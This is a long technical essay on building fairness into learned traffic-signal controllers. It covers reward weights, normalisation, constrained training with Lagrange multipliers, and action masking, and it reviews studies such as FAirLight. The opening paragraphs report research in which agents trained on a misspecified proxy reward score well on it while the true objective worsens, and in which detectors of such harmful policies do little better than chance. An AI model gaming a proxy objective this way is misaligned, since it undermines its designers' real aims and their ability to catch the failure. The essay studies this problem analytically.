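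This evidence suggests that wrong weights are less dangerous than wrong measures, but it covers only nine rewards, and the result depends on how far off the weights were. In the game, a larger network performed well despite the wrong weights. With longer training, the real score rose at first and then fell.

Checking that the reward correlates with the real aim does not rule out such failures. The two stayed positively correlated in most of the settings, but training on the reward could still damage the aim. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. For the average-speed reward, their three detectors ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

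### Weights multiply measurement errors

A weight applies only to what the sensors record. If they register one pedestrian in five, a pedestrian weight of 2.5 has the effect of one of 0.5. Raising it to 12.5 would correct the average, but crossings where the sensors work well would then get too much green time.

The Sydney data show how large this variation can be. Suppose a city corrects its button-press estimates by Levinson's average factor of 2.2 at every crossing and gives pedestrian waiting a weight of 2.42. The effective weight would be 1.66 at the crossing with the highest correct factor, 3.21, and 3.94 at the one with the lowest, 1.35. Effective weights could therefore differ by a factor of more than two between crossings with the same official weight.

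The threshold for the 30-second target also depends on these counts. If Sydney had 20 percent more pedestrians than estimated and the savings grew in proportion, the threshold would fall from 2.42 to about 2.0.

A weight that looks like a preference can partly make up for poor data. In the Manchester study, some rewards put 95 percent of the weight on pedestrians. The sensors registered only whether anyone was waiting to cross, so some of that weight may have made up for pedestrians the sensors didn't count.

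Measuring only one part of the road leads to a similar bias. One of the faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tested counted only the speed of cars near the merge, and performance on the real objective got worse. They compare this to a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. No weight on highway speeds could correct this, because the reward leaves out delay on local streets.

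### A choice about whose time to save

The weights in a combined reward determine how much one person's time counts relative to another's. With weights of 7 for the main road and 4 for the side road, one second on the main road counts as much as 1.75 seconds on the side road. A city can use measurements to predict how much delay a given ratio will cause, but not to determine which ratio is right.

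Levinson describes three possible ways to weigh pedestrians' delay. Minimising vehicle delay gives pedestrians no direct weight. Minimising everyone's delay counts each person, but can still leave pedestrians with long waits. Giving pedestrians extra weight accounts for their worse waiting conditions, for example polluted air and danger beside a busy road rather than a seat in an air-conditioned car.

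Levinson's threshold of 2.42 makes this choice easy to discuss, because residents can say whether a minute on the kerb should count that much. Most weights in learned signals are harder to judge. The mixed-traffic study chose its weights through preliminary experiments meant to balance efficiency, fairness and safety. Few people could say whether 0.2 is the right weight for the variance of normalised queue lengths, and the number doesn't show how much delay the designers would accept to help a neglected road. Designers who try out weights until the results look good make that trade-off without having to state it.

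### Normalising the terms

Designers usually handle mismatched units by dividing each term by a typical or maximum value, so that every term runs from 0 to 1. This makes the weights easier to compare and can make training easier. Designers must still choose how much of one aim to trade for another, because dividing a term by a constant is the same as changing its weight.

In the three-policy example, the longest waits are 50 seconds on the main road and 90 on the side road. Dividing each road's wait by its maximum gives totals of 1.20 for P, 1.27 for Q and 1.22 for R, so P is chosen because it has the lowest total. If the designer expects main-road waits of up to 60 seconds and divides by 60, R is chosen with 1.06, against 1.17 for both P and Q. The assumed maximum therefore determines which road waits longer, and Q is chosen in neither case.

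Normalising can also hide long waits. One of the speed-based rewards in the Manchester study divides the pedestrians' total waiting time by a desirable maximum and caps the result at 1. If that maximum were 120 seconds, four people who had each waited 30 seconds would reach the cap. The penalty would then stay the same however much longer they waited and however many people joined them.

### Ranking the aims

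A designer can also put the aims in a strict order. The controller then uses the second aim only to choose among the policies that do best on the first. This avoids converting one aim into another, so it suits collision prevention, where no amount of saved time should justify a crash. The mixed-traffic controller does this in part, using a fixed rule that overrides any unsafe decision to enter the intersection, whatever reward the vehicle might have earned.

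Strict ordering works less well when both aims concern waiting time. If the side road is ranked first, the controller chooses R, and if the main road is ranked first, it chooses P. Exact ties between waiting times are rare, so the second aim hardly ever has an effect. As with the tie-breaking version of the max-min rule, saving one second on the first aim would justify almost any delay on the second.

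A tolerance makes the order less rigid. Suppose the designer accepts any side-road wait within 40 seconds of the best one available. Both Q and R qualify, and the designer chooses Q because its main-road wait is shorter. In this example, the tolerance has the same effect as a 60-second limit on the side road's mean wait.

### Learning many policies and choosing afterwards

Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, argue that people find it hard to say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness. Their program therefore learns a range of policies, none of which is worse than another on every aim, and the user picks one after seeing what each achieves.

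The method they use trains a single network to aim for different results:

1. The user sets a target for each aim and the number of steps in which to reach it.
2. The network receives these targets together with the current state, and chooses an action.
3. After each step, the program subtracts the rewards just received from the targets and reduces the number of steps by one.

The network learns from recorded runs which action in a given state was followed by a given result. Because it works towards targets instead of maximising a weighted sum, it could in principle produce Q as well as P and R. Training with many sets of fixed weights would not produce Q, because every set selects P or R.

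Cimpean and colleagues tested the method on simulated hiring and on detecting card fraud. In the hiring test, the program had to build a productive team of 100 people while treating men and women equally. It achieved high fairness with only a small loss of performance. The trade-offs were larger in fraud detection, where the program had to treat customers from two continents equally.

Two other measures assess fairness between individuals by comparing how the program treats similar people. In the hiring test, policies that did well on one of these measures did poorly on the other. The usefulness of a range of policies therefore depends on the measures that go into it, and the user generally has to choose those before training.

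Cimpean and colleagues did not test the method on traffic signals, where other limitations would matter. The number of possible trade-offs can grow exponentially with the number of aims, so nobody could examine them all, and the published results highlight a representative selection. Fairness over a long period also doesn't guarantee fairness over shorter periods within it. A signal could treat two roads equally over a whole day and still give one of them far too little green time for an hour.

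The method leaves the value judgement with the user but makes it clearer. A city council can more easily discuss whether the side road should wait 90, 60 or 20 seconds than whether the weights should be 7 and 4.

### When fairness costs no efficiency

These difficulties matter most when helping one road harms another. When a better policy helps both, a rough weight may be good enough. The mixed-traffic study is the best recent evidence for this. It simulated 18 intersections in Colorado Springs, with robot vehicles making up 40 to 90 percent of traffic, and ran each set-up ten times.

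The table compares the paper's controller, without the rerouting, to an earlier learned controller that had no fairness term. An approach counts as starved while its average wait exceeds 60 seconds.

| Robot share and controller | Average wait | Longest starvation | 99th percentile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent: earlier controller | 6.42 s | 437 s | 151 s |
| 40 percent: with fairness term | 5.69 s | 243 s | 107 s |
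| 90 percent: earlier controller | about 5.5 s | 375 s | 128 s |
| 90 percent: with fairness term | 3.71 s | 140 s | 61 s |

The new controller did better on every measure at both shares of robot vehicles. With ordinary traffic signals and no robot vehicles, the average wait was 7.09 seconds, and at least one approach was starved for the entire 500-second measurement period.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* attributes much of the reduction in starvation to the fairness penalty, and suggests that preventing starvation also improved efficiency. That is plausible, because a neglected queue can grow until it blocks other traffic. But the new controller also received collision warnings, and the study did not test a version without the fairness penalty. If queues run from 0 to 1, that penalty can never exceed 0.05, so the other changes may explain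 a good part of the improvement.

The results show that a weighted reward can reduce starvation and average waits at the same time when the existing controller is poor at both, but they don't cover controllers so good that one road can gain only if another loses. Even the best version without rerouting left an approach with average waits above 60 seconds for more than two minutes, and its reward includes no standard for judging whether that is acceptable.

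## Training a controller under fairness limits

A limit on waiting time could serve as a fairness standard. The designer keeps the reward for moving traffic and adds a separate requirement, for example that the mean wait on the side road not exceed 60 seconds. The designer then trains the controller to find the policy with the highest return among those that meet the requirement.

### The constrained problem

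Researchers usually describe a learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs. After every action, the program receives the reward and, separately, one number for each cost, such as the waiting on the side road. The task is to

maximise V(π), subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁, C₂(π) ≤ d₂, …

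Here π is the policy, V is its expected return, C₁ and C₂ are its expected costs, and d₁ and d₂ are the limits. For example, d₁ might be 60 seconds for the mean wait on the side road, and d₂ might be 45 seconds for the mean wait at a pedestrian crossing.

Many studies discount costs the same way as rewards, which makes the limits harder to interpret. With γ = 0.99 per second, a cost of 1 every second adds up to 100. A designer would have to set the limit to 2 to keep a road from having an overlong queue more than 2 percent of the time, and the first few minutes would count most. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses long-run averages instead, so the designer can write each limit in its original units.

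### Averages, peaks and probabilities

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates limits on a total or an average from limits that must hold at every time step. A designer can also limit a probability. At a signal, these give very different protection:

- An average limit might require a mean side-road wait of at most 60 seconds. One driver can still wait five minutes if enough others wait only briefly.
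- A peak limit applies at every moment. It might require that no driver ever wait more than 60 seconds.
- A probability limit might allow a wait of more than 60 seconds in at most one hour out of twenty. It does not restrict how long the wait can be in that hour.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how loose an average limit can be. A program can repeat an action that earns one point and does one unit of damage, or it can stop. If the damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy repeats the action five times and then stops. If only the average damage is limited to 5 units, one optimal policy continues with probability 5/6 each time. About a third of its runs then do more than 5 units of damage, and about one in 38 does 20 or more.

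The first of these limits applies to a total, and every run must meet it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a separate kind of constraint. A city might use it to cap the total time an approach is starved on any day.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a strict enough limit on an average can also enforce a limit on a probability. Suppose the average limit applies to the number of seconds in an hour during which some driver has already waited more than 60 seconds. If the expected number is at most 0.05, the chance of any such wait in that hour is at most 5 percent, because even one such wait makes the count at least 1.

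Training under the converted limit would reject some signals that the city would accept. For example, a signal that keeps one driver waiting 30 seconds too long once in 50 hours has a 2 percent chance of a breach in any hour, which is well within the city's 5 percent limit. But its expected excess wait is 0.6 seconds per hour, twelve times the converted limit.

Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst few percent of outcomes, such as the longest 5 percent of waits. Unlike the 95th percentile, this average rises whenever those waits get longer.

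### The case for limits

A limit is attractive mainly because it is stated in seconds, which residents can discuss more easily than a weight. It also keeps its meaning when traffic changes, whereas the effect of a weight depends on demand.

Each group can have its own limit, so the designer does not have to decide how many seconds of a driver's time equal one second of a pedestrian's. A policy that keeps the side road waiting longer than its limit allows is unacceptable, however much time it saves on the main road.

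This last advantage depends on how the designer writes the limit. If the limit applies to the average wait across all approaches, a short wait on one can offset a long wait on another. If it applies over a long period, days with short waits can offset days with long ones.

Limits also have weaknesses. Once a wait is within the limit, only the reward can push training to reduce it further. Small differences near the limit can also have large effects. The three policies in the earlier example have mean waits on the main and side roads of 10 and 90 seconds (P), 30 and 60 seconds (Q), and 50 and 20 seconds (R). If every policy must keep the side road's mean wait within 60 seconds, Q is the best choice. If Q's side-road wait were 61 seconds, only R would qualify, and the main road's mean wait would rise from 30 to 50 seconds.

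### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit

The usual training method turns the constrained problem back into a series of weighted ones. It gives each limit its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, and changes that weight as training proceeds. For the three policies, with an average limit of 60 seconds on the side road, the method works as follows:

1. Start with some value of λ, such as 0.5.
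2. Find the policy with the lowest total of main-road wait + λ × side-road wait.
3. Measure the side-road wait under that policy, and add 0.01 × (side-road wait − 60) to λ. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
4. Return to step 2.

λ rises when the side-road wait is above 60 seconds and falls when it is below 60. A higher λ gives the side road more weight in the next round. The table shows the first seven rounds.

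| Round | λ | Total for P | Total for Q | Total for R | Chosen | Side-road wait | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 55 | 60 | 60 | P | 90 s | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 82 | 78 | 66 | R | 20 s | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 46 | 54 | 58 | P | 90 s | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 73 | 72 | 64 | R | 20 s | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 37 | 48 | 56 | P | 90 s | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 64 | 66 | 62 | R | 20 s | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 28 | 42 | 54 | P | 90 s | 0.5 |

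After the seventh round, λ is back at 0.5, and the cycle repeats forever. Each cycle uses P four times and R three times, so the side road's average wait is (4 × 90 + 3 × 20)/7, or exactly 60 seconds. This technically meets a limit on the average wait, and the main road's average of 27.1 seconds is shorter than the 30 seconds its drivers would wait under Q.

But side-road users wait 90 seconds in four rounds out of seven, and training never chooses Q. Stopping training after a round that chose P leaves a signal that breaks the limit, while stopping after R leaves one that delays the main road far more than necessary. Averaging the multiplier over the cycle gives 0.5, which selects P.

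Smaller steps do not help, because training still switches between P and R in the ratio of four to three. If each round adds only 0.001 times the excess, λ stays close to 4/7, or about 0.57, where P and R both total 61.4 and Q totals 64.3.

The value 4/7 is still useful to know, because tightening the side road's average limit by one second would lengthen the main road's average wait by 4/7 of a second. A city considering a 50-second limit could see that it would add 5.7 seconds to the main road's average wait. With a fixed weight, the designer chooses this trade-off first and finds out afterwards what wait it leads to.

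### Is a multiplier only a weight found automatically?

The controller still maximises a weighted reward, but the computer picks the weight, λ, instead of the designer. Within any one round where λ is 0.5, the controller behaves exactly as it would if the designer had fixed the weight at 0.5.

Over many rounds, however, no fixed weight gives average waits of 27.1 and 60 seconds, because every weight selects either P or R, except at the tie. At the tie, P every day, R every day and any mixture of the two have the same weighted reward, so there is no reason to use P four times in seven. The changing multiplier produces the right mixture because it responds to the measured wait.

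*Position* (2025) argues that deep learning should use constraints rather than fixed penalties. It points out that a fixed weight determines which problem the program solves, while the step size of a multiplier (0.01 in the example) affects only how well the program solves the problem defined by the limits. A designer can therefore tune the step size without changing the aim. Finding a suitable fixed weight also takes repeated training, while a multiplier can reach the target in a single run. In one experiment, the multiplier method reached 84 percent accuracy at the required level. The fixed penalty that came closest to the target gave an acceptable solution, but with only 74 percent accuracy.

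*Position* also describes a problem on which the simplest version of the multiplier method never settles, for much the same reason as in the signal example. If a designer wants Q, adjusting the weight on the side road's wait automatically is no better than setting it by hand.

With a peak limit, training does settle on Q. Suppose the side road's mean wait must stay within 60 seconds in every round. Only the part of the wait above 60 seconds is then penalized, which is 30 seconds for P and zero for Q and R. With λ at 0.5, P has the lowest total (10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25), so training selects it and λ rises to 0.8. P's total is then 34, compared with 30 for Q and 50 for R, so training selects Q. Q's wait is within the limit, so λ stays at 0.8.

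The cycle disappears because R's 40 spare seconds no longer cancel P's 30 excess seconds. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same correction for programs that mix several policies, penalising a breach but giving no credit for slack. The correction works only if the program calculates the excess for each policy before averaging. The formal version in the paper's appendix applies the correction to the mixture as a whole, so a mixture of P and R that averages 60 seconds would still pass.

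The sceptic can fairly reply that once the cost counts only seconds above 60, a fixed weight of 0.8 also selects Q, as does any other weight above two-thirds. Q is chosen because the limit is written into the cost. The multiplier has the smaller benefit of saving the designer from having to find a large enough weight, which matters when there are many limits or when demand changes.

The stricter limit also makes main-road drivers wait longer, an average of 30 seconds under Q instead of 27.1. Q's 60 seconds is a mean over the drivers in a round, so protecting each driver would require a further limit on individual waits.

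### Letting the policy see the multiplier

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (*IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, 2023) accept that the multiplier may never settle and make its movement part of the controller.

The main example is a robot that moves between a base and two regions, A and B. From the base it must go to A or B. From either region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. The robot can achieve this by tossing a coin at every choice, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each of the three places.

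No fixed reward weights will train the robot to spend a third of its time in each of A and B. Suppose a step at the base earns 1 point and steps in A and B earn λ_A and λ_B. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for A and B to get a third each. If λ_A is above 1 and larger than λ_B, the robot stays in A forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the robot cannot learn from the reward which policies meet the limits.

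The proposed method, called state augmentation, has a training stage and an operating stage:

1. During training, draw values of the multipliers at random and show them to the policy as part of the state. Reward the policy with the weighted reward that these multipliers define. A single network thereby learns what to do for every setting of the weights.
2. In operation, start all multipliers at zero and run the policy for a fixed period.
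3. After each period, raise the multiplier of every requirement that the controller missed and lower those of the others, though never below zero. Keep doing this for as long as the controller runs.

In the robot example, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran 1,000 periods of ten steps. In the plotted periods, the robot never spent exactly the required third of its time in region A, but its average over the whole run was one third. They also ran ordinary multiplier training, in which the policy must relearn after every change of weight. The multiplier crossed the critical value after about 382,000 periods, but the robot's behaviour changed only after about 390,000. This delay made the temporary breaches larger.

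In a harder test, the robot had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met the four requirements. The paper also proves that long-run averages will meet the limits with probability 1 and that the reward will come close to the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit by some margin.

The multiplier acts as a memory here because, unless it has hit zero, it is proportional to the total shortfall so far. It plays a similar role to the running gap between two roads that Raeis and Leon-Garcia include in their controller's state. This answers the sceptic better than automatic tuning does, since the finished controller contains a family of policies and, unlike a reward with fixed weights, a rule for switching between them.

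It does not help the driver on the side road, though. With the three signal policies, the network would learn to use P when λ is below 4/7 and R when it is above. Starting from zero, λ would enter the same cycle after one period, and side-road users would again wait 90 seconds in four periods out of seven. How much this matters depends on the length of a period. If it is a day, a side-road commuter has a long wait on most days. If it is an hour, someone who always travels at different times has a similar average wait to everyone else, but someone who crosses only once may have a long wait and no later trip to offset it.

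*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, so the policy can take into account how much of the allowance remains. It also reduces the reward when that cost exceeds the limit. The method works for limits on averages, probabilities and conditional value at risk. At an intersection, the corresponding addition to the state would be how long the driver at the front of each queue has waited.

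According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a 2022 design sets the reward to minus infinity once the program has used up its allowance, to meet the limit with probability 1. The 2026 method instead uses a bounded penalty based on how much each action changes the remaining allowance. This made it possible to prove bounds on both the lost reward and the total breach of the limit.

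### FAirLight: limits on green time and emissions

Haydari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) applied limits to real signal data in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers*. They developed their controller, FAirLight, at the University of California, Davis. Haydari (2024) describes it in full in *Towards Efficient and Secure Intelligent Transportation Services*.

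The reward penalises delay and stops. For fairness, the peak limit is that no direction should have green for more than 45 seconds. Haydari trained the controller with a stricter limit of 35 seconds to leave a margin. The average limit is on carbon dioxide emissions, which should stay below the amount a simple formula predicts from the number of vehicles present. Haydari lowered that amount by 10 percent, also to leave a margin.

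FAirLight learns separate estimates of future reward and future cost, and a multiplier sets how much the cost counts. It applies the green-time limit as a penalty that lowers the reward and raises the cost when a green runs too long. The controller can therefore still exceed the limit if a long green earns enough reward. The penalty and the emissions cost also share a single limit, so low emissions can make up for overlong greens.

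Haydari tested FAirLight in the traffic simulator CityFlow, at one artificial intersection and on a 16-intersection network with an hour of recorded traffic from Hangzhou, China. The table shows the Hangzhou results, averaged over the last 100 training runs. SAC-GNN uses the same learning method without the limits. CoLight and DQN are other learned controllers.

| Controller | Average travel time | Average queue | Green-time breaches |
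|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 407.0 s | 20.0 vehicles | 11,572 |
| DQN | 355.9 s | 13.1 vehicles | 4,892 |
| CoLight | 342.0 s | 12.2 vehicles | 4,031 |
| SAC-GNN | 341.7 s | 11.5 vehicles | 1,266 |
| FAirLight | 337.7 s | 11.1 vehicles | 277 |

Compared with SAC-GNN, FAirLight cut breaches of the fairness limits by 78 percent and emissions by 4.7 percent, and it slightly reduced travel time. This is one of the better comparisons in the field because the two controllers differ mainly in the fairness limits. At the single intersection, FAirLight had 5 breaches, SAC-GNN had 41 and DQN had 24. Max-pressure had none, but its average travel time was 392 seconds, compared with 156 for FAirLight.

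Haydari also trained a version that put both requirements into the reward as a weighted sum, without a separate cost. At the single intersection, this version produced about the same emissions as the full design but more overlong greens. This is some evidence that a separate cost works better than a weighted penalty, although the result depends on the weights Haydari chose.

Haydari measures fairness by how long greens last and reports no distribution of waits. Max-pressure averaged 723 breaches at each intersection, but an hour has room for only 80 greens of 45 seconds, so the count must include every step during which a green was too long. Some of those steps may have harmed nobody because no one was waiting at the red light. A signal could also respect the limit and still starve a side road by alternating between the main road's through traffic and its left turns.

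The emissions limit rises with the number of vehicles present, so a congested network has a larger allowance. In Hangzhou, the fixed-time plan therefore had far fewer emissions breaches than FAirLight (572 against 1,084), although it emitted 56 percent more. Early in training at the single intersection, emissions were low because traffic in one direction was stuck, and idling vehicles emit less. A limit on emissions alone could therefore encourage the starvation that the limit on green time is meant to prevent.

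### Limits on skipped phases in a network

Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, limit how often the signal passes over a movement. Each intersection has its own controller, which chooses among eight phases. They defined three limits:

- GreenTime limits how long a light can stay green.
- PhaseSkip limits how many times in a row the signal can change phase without choosing a particular phase.
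- GreenSkip does the same for each individual light, which may be green in several phases.

Neither skip limit alone prevents the simplest kind of starvation, where the signal keeps the main road green forever, because both counters rise only when the phase changes. GreenTime would detect that signal, but not one that switches between two main-road phases.

GreenTime and GreenSkip together limit the length of a red. Suppose a green can last at most 40 seconds, a change takes 5 seconds, and the signal can skip a light at most three times. Up to four other phases and five changes can then pass before the light turns green again, so the longest red is 4 × 40 + 5 × 5 = 185 seconds. A driver far back in a long queue may have to wait through more than one such red.

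The program's cost is the share of lights (or phases) that break the limit, averaged over all intersections, and the same multiplier applies at every intersection. Earlier multi-agent methods updated the multiplier from estimates that are unreliable early in training. Satheesh and Powell instead train an extra neural network to predict the cost directly and update the multiplier from its predictions.

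The simulations covered one hour in each city, using recorded traffic from 16 intersections in Hangzhou, 12 in Jinan and 48 in New York. The three competing learning methods, MAPPO, IPPO and QTRAN, multiplied the same cost by a fixed weight and subtracted it from the reward. The table shows how the controller with the multiplier differed from each method, averaged over the three cities.

| Competing method | Throughput, one limit at a time | Delay, one limit at a time | Throughput, all limits | Delay, all limits |
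|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | +32.9% | −14.2% | +20.6% | −8.3% |
| IPPO | +4.3% | −2.7% | −2.3% | +0.6% |
| QTRAN | +32.7% | −16.1% | +8.9% | −4.3% |

The comparison with MAPPO is the most informative because the new controller builds on it. Its gains over MAPPO suggest that an adjustable multiplier can work much better than a fixed weight, though a better choice of fixed weight might have narrowed the gap. The new controller has a small advantage over IPPO, in which each intersection learns independently, but none when all three limits apply. In Hangzhou with the GreenSkip limit, the new controller's throughput was 14 percent lower than IPPO's and its delay was 18 percent higher.

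The new controller broke the limits least often in almost every combination of city and limit, and IPPO often broke the GreenSkip limit. With all three limits, the multiplier therefore improved compliance and added little delay. But Satheesh and Powell do not report how waiting times varied between drivers or roads, so fewer skipped greens are indirect evidence of fairness.

Averaging over the network also weakens the safeguard against offsetting a breach with gains elsewhere. Each intersection has 12 lights, so one light that permanently breaks its limit in New York adds only 1/576, or 0.17 percent, to the network's cost. A program could meet a 1 percent limit while permanently starving five side-road movements. Satheesh and Powell acknowledge that a shared cost cannot correct breaches at individual intersections, but say separate cost estimates would make training much more computationally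 demanding. In the test with all three limits, they also added the three costs together, so a low cost on one could offset a high cost on another.

Limits set for other purposes can work against fairness. *Constrained traffic signal control under competing public transport priority requests*, from the Technical University of Dresden, uses a multiplier and a cost estimator to prevent unsafe, frequent phase changes at one simulated intersection. The controller shortened queues and reduced delays for public transport passengers compared with other advanced controllers. But a strict limit on phase changes makes it harder to release a lone car from a side road, so a designer who adds a waiting limit would have to check that the signal can meet both limits.

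### A floor under Jain's index

A designer can also set a limit on a measure of equality. In *AdaFair-MARL*, Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025) require Jain's index to stay above a chosen floor and enforce the floor with a multiplier. They tested this in a simulation where three agents with different skills resuscitate a hospital patient, not on traffic. The index measures how equally the agents share the tasks. The table shows averages over five runs.

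| Method | Multiplier or weight | Task success | Jain's index | Share of episodes meeting the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed weight | 10 | 0.87 | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed weight | 30 | 0.90 | 0.47 | – |
| Floor of 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Floor of 0.65 | 5.6 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Floor of 0.75 | 7.4 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Floor of 0.85 | 20.0 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

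Stricter floors led to more equal workloads, and the agents still completed the task in at least 86 percent of episodes. However, the figures for the 0.75 floor are inconsistent, because an index that reached 0.75 in 99 percent of episodes would average at least 0.74, and the reported average is 0.67. The averages are therefore safer to rely on than the compliance rates, and by that measure only the floors of 0.55 and 0.85 were clearly met.

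At the strictest floor, the multiplier ended every run at 20, the highest value the program allowed. A multiplier stuck at that cap is equivalent to a fixed weight of 20. Strangely, a fixed weight of 30 also gave less equality than multipliers below 8. The fixed-weight versions may have used a different form of penalty, and if so, the comparison is weak evidence about the multiplier itself.

Ekpo and colleagues allocated tasks, but a traffic signal allocates waiting time, and waits can be equal even when they are all long. A minimum on the fairness index would therefore need to be combined with a limit on the waits.

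### When there are very many groups

Separate limits for each group can fail to protect people who belong to two groups. Suppose a city limits the mean wait of everyone on the side road to 60 seconds, and the mean wait of all pedestrians to 60 seconds as well. On the side road, 90 drivers wait 30 seconds each and 10 pedestrians wait 150 seconds each. On the main road, 40 pedestrians wait 30 seconds each. The side road's mean is 42 seconds and the pedestrians' mean is 54 seconds, so the signal meets both limits even though the side-road pedestrians wait 150 seconds.

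Adding a limit for each combination quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being on foot or travelling at night, define 1,024 combined groups. Eaton and colleagues avoid handling every group in every round by treating training as a game between a learner and a regulator:

1. The regulator finds the group that falls furthest short of its requirement and puts all the available weight on it. If no group falls short, all weights are zero.
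2. The learner finds the best policy for the resulting weighted reward.
3. Both steps repeat, and each side responds to the average of what the other has done so far.
4. The result is a random mixture of all the policies that the learner found.

The regulator still has to find the worst-served group, but when groups are defined by combinations of characteristics, it can often do so without checking each group. Eaton and colleagues prove that, for some versions of the method, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The version they tested is simpler and lacks this guarantee.

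Their experiment had only three groups and no traffic. A program moved between points in a small network, earning rewards for the group each point belonged to. Without limits, the best policy was to go to a point in the most rewarding group and stay there. With a minimum average reward of 0.04 for each group, the method met all three requirements after a few rounds. Higher minimums made the groups more equal but reduced the total reward. The experiment shows that the method works on a simple problem, but not how well it would work with hundreds of groups.

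The problem of P and R returns with the mixture. Eaton and colleagues warn that any single policy in it may badly break a limit, which matters when people care about one particular occasion and not only the average. Small groups would also be hard to measure at a real intersection. A signal may detect only a few side-road pedestrians on a winter night, and it may not count those who arrive after the first button press.

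Limits can also be combined with a reward that favours whoever is worst served. *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, adds constraints to the max-min rule and tests the result on building heating control, robot movement and traffic management that takes emissions into account. Of the three signal policies, R is best under the max-min rule alone, with a longest mean wait of 50 seconds. If the main road also has a peak limit of 40 seconds, R is ruled out and Q is best, because its longest mean wait is 60 seconds, compared with 90 for P.

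## Fixed limits in the signal controller, and who sets them

A policy trained under a limit can still break it, especially in traffic unlike its training data. A fixed limit is a rule in the signal controller that the learned policy cannot override. The policy still picks the phases, but only from the choices the rule allows.

### Rules that a signal can enforce

The most direct rule against starvation is a maximum red, the longest time an approach can go without green. A fixed phase order also gives every approach a turn, provided each green has a maximum length. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) rejects a fixed order because it makes the signal less flexible. At the simulated intersection in Lemgo, Germany, a fixed order would always give green to traffic from both west and east before giving it to the west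 alone. When far more cars come from the west, skipping the shared phase clears more traffic.

A cap on skipped phases lets the signal pass over an approach a few times but not indefinitely. Satheesh and Powell trained their controller to respect such a cap. It would become a fixed limit if the controller blocked any choice that broke it instead of penalizing that choice. A maximum green time is weaker on its own, because the signal can still deny the side road a green by alternating between two main-road phases.

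For pedestrians, the length of the cycle, which is the time the signal takes to serve every phase once, matters most. If the cycle lasts C seconds and the walk signal g seconds, someone who arrives at a random moment waits (C − g)²/(2C) seconds on average. The table uses the six-second walk that WalkSydney complained about, and assumes two phase changes per cycle, with five seconds lost at each.

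| Cycle length | Longest wait for the walk signal | Average wait | Share of the cycle lost to changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 s | 114 s | 54 s | 8% |
| 90 s | 84 s | 39 s | 11% |
| 60 s | 54 s | 24 s | 17% |

A cap on the cycle length protects pedestrians even when no sensor counts them, but it reduces green time for every vehicle.

### Blocking a choice or ignoring it

Müller and Sabatelli enforce their rules with action masking. They represent the permitted phase changes as a graph, with a point for each phase and an arrow for each change. Each phase also has an arrow back to itself, which closes when the phase reaches its maximum length. Before each decision, the program finds the phases that can be reached by an open arrow and sets the probability of all others to zero.

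The same graph contains the safety rules. A pedestrian crossing phase must last at least 10 seconds, and all lights must stay red for more than six seconds before green passes from the east–west road to the north–south road.

They also blocked some behaviour that was safe but likely to annoy drivers. Their earlier controllers sometimes stopped the east–west traffic, held every light red, and then gave the green back to the east–west road because new cars had arrived there. Blocking this made training faster and more stable, but the finished controller performed slightly worse.

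*IG-RL* (2020), which trains controllers for very large road networks, lets the policy choose a forbidden action but does not carry it out. For example, a phase must last at least five seconds, so an attempt to change it sooner has no effect. The training program then has to record what the signal actually did, or the policy would learn about the effects of phase changes that never took place.

### One decision, second by second

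Suppose an intersection has three phases: the main road's through traffic, the main road's left turns, and the side road. Yellow lasts three seconds, all-red lasts two, and every green lasts at least ten. The controller decides once a second. A driver stops at the side road's red light at second 0, and the rule requires the light to turn green within 90 seconds.

At second 72, the main road's through traffic has had green for longer than the minimum. The controller then does the following:

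1. For each choice, it calculates the earliest moment at which the side road could get green. If the main road keeps its green for one more second, the answer is 73 + 5 = 78. If the signal changes to the side road now, it is 72 + 5 = 77. If it changes to the left turns first, it is 72 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 92, because the left turns need their minimum green and a second change follows.
2. It blocks every choice with a result above 90, which here means the left turns.
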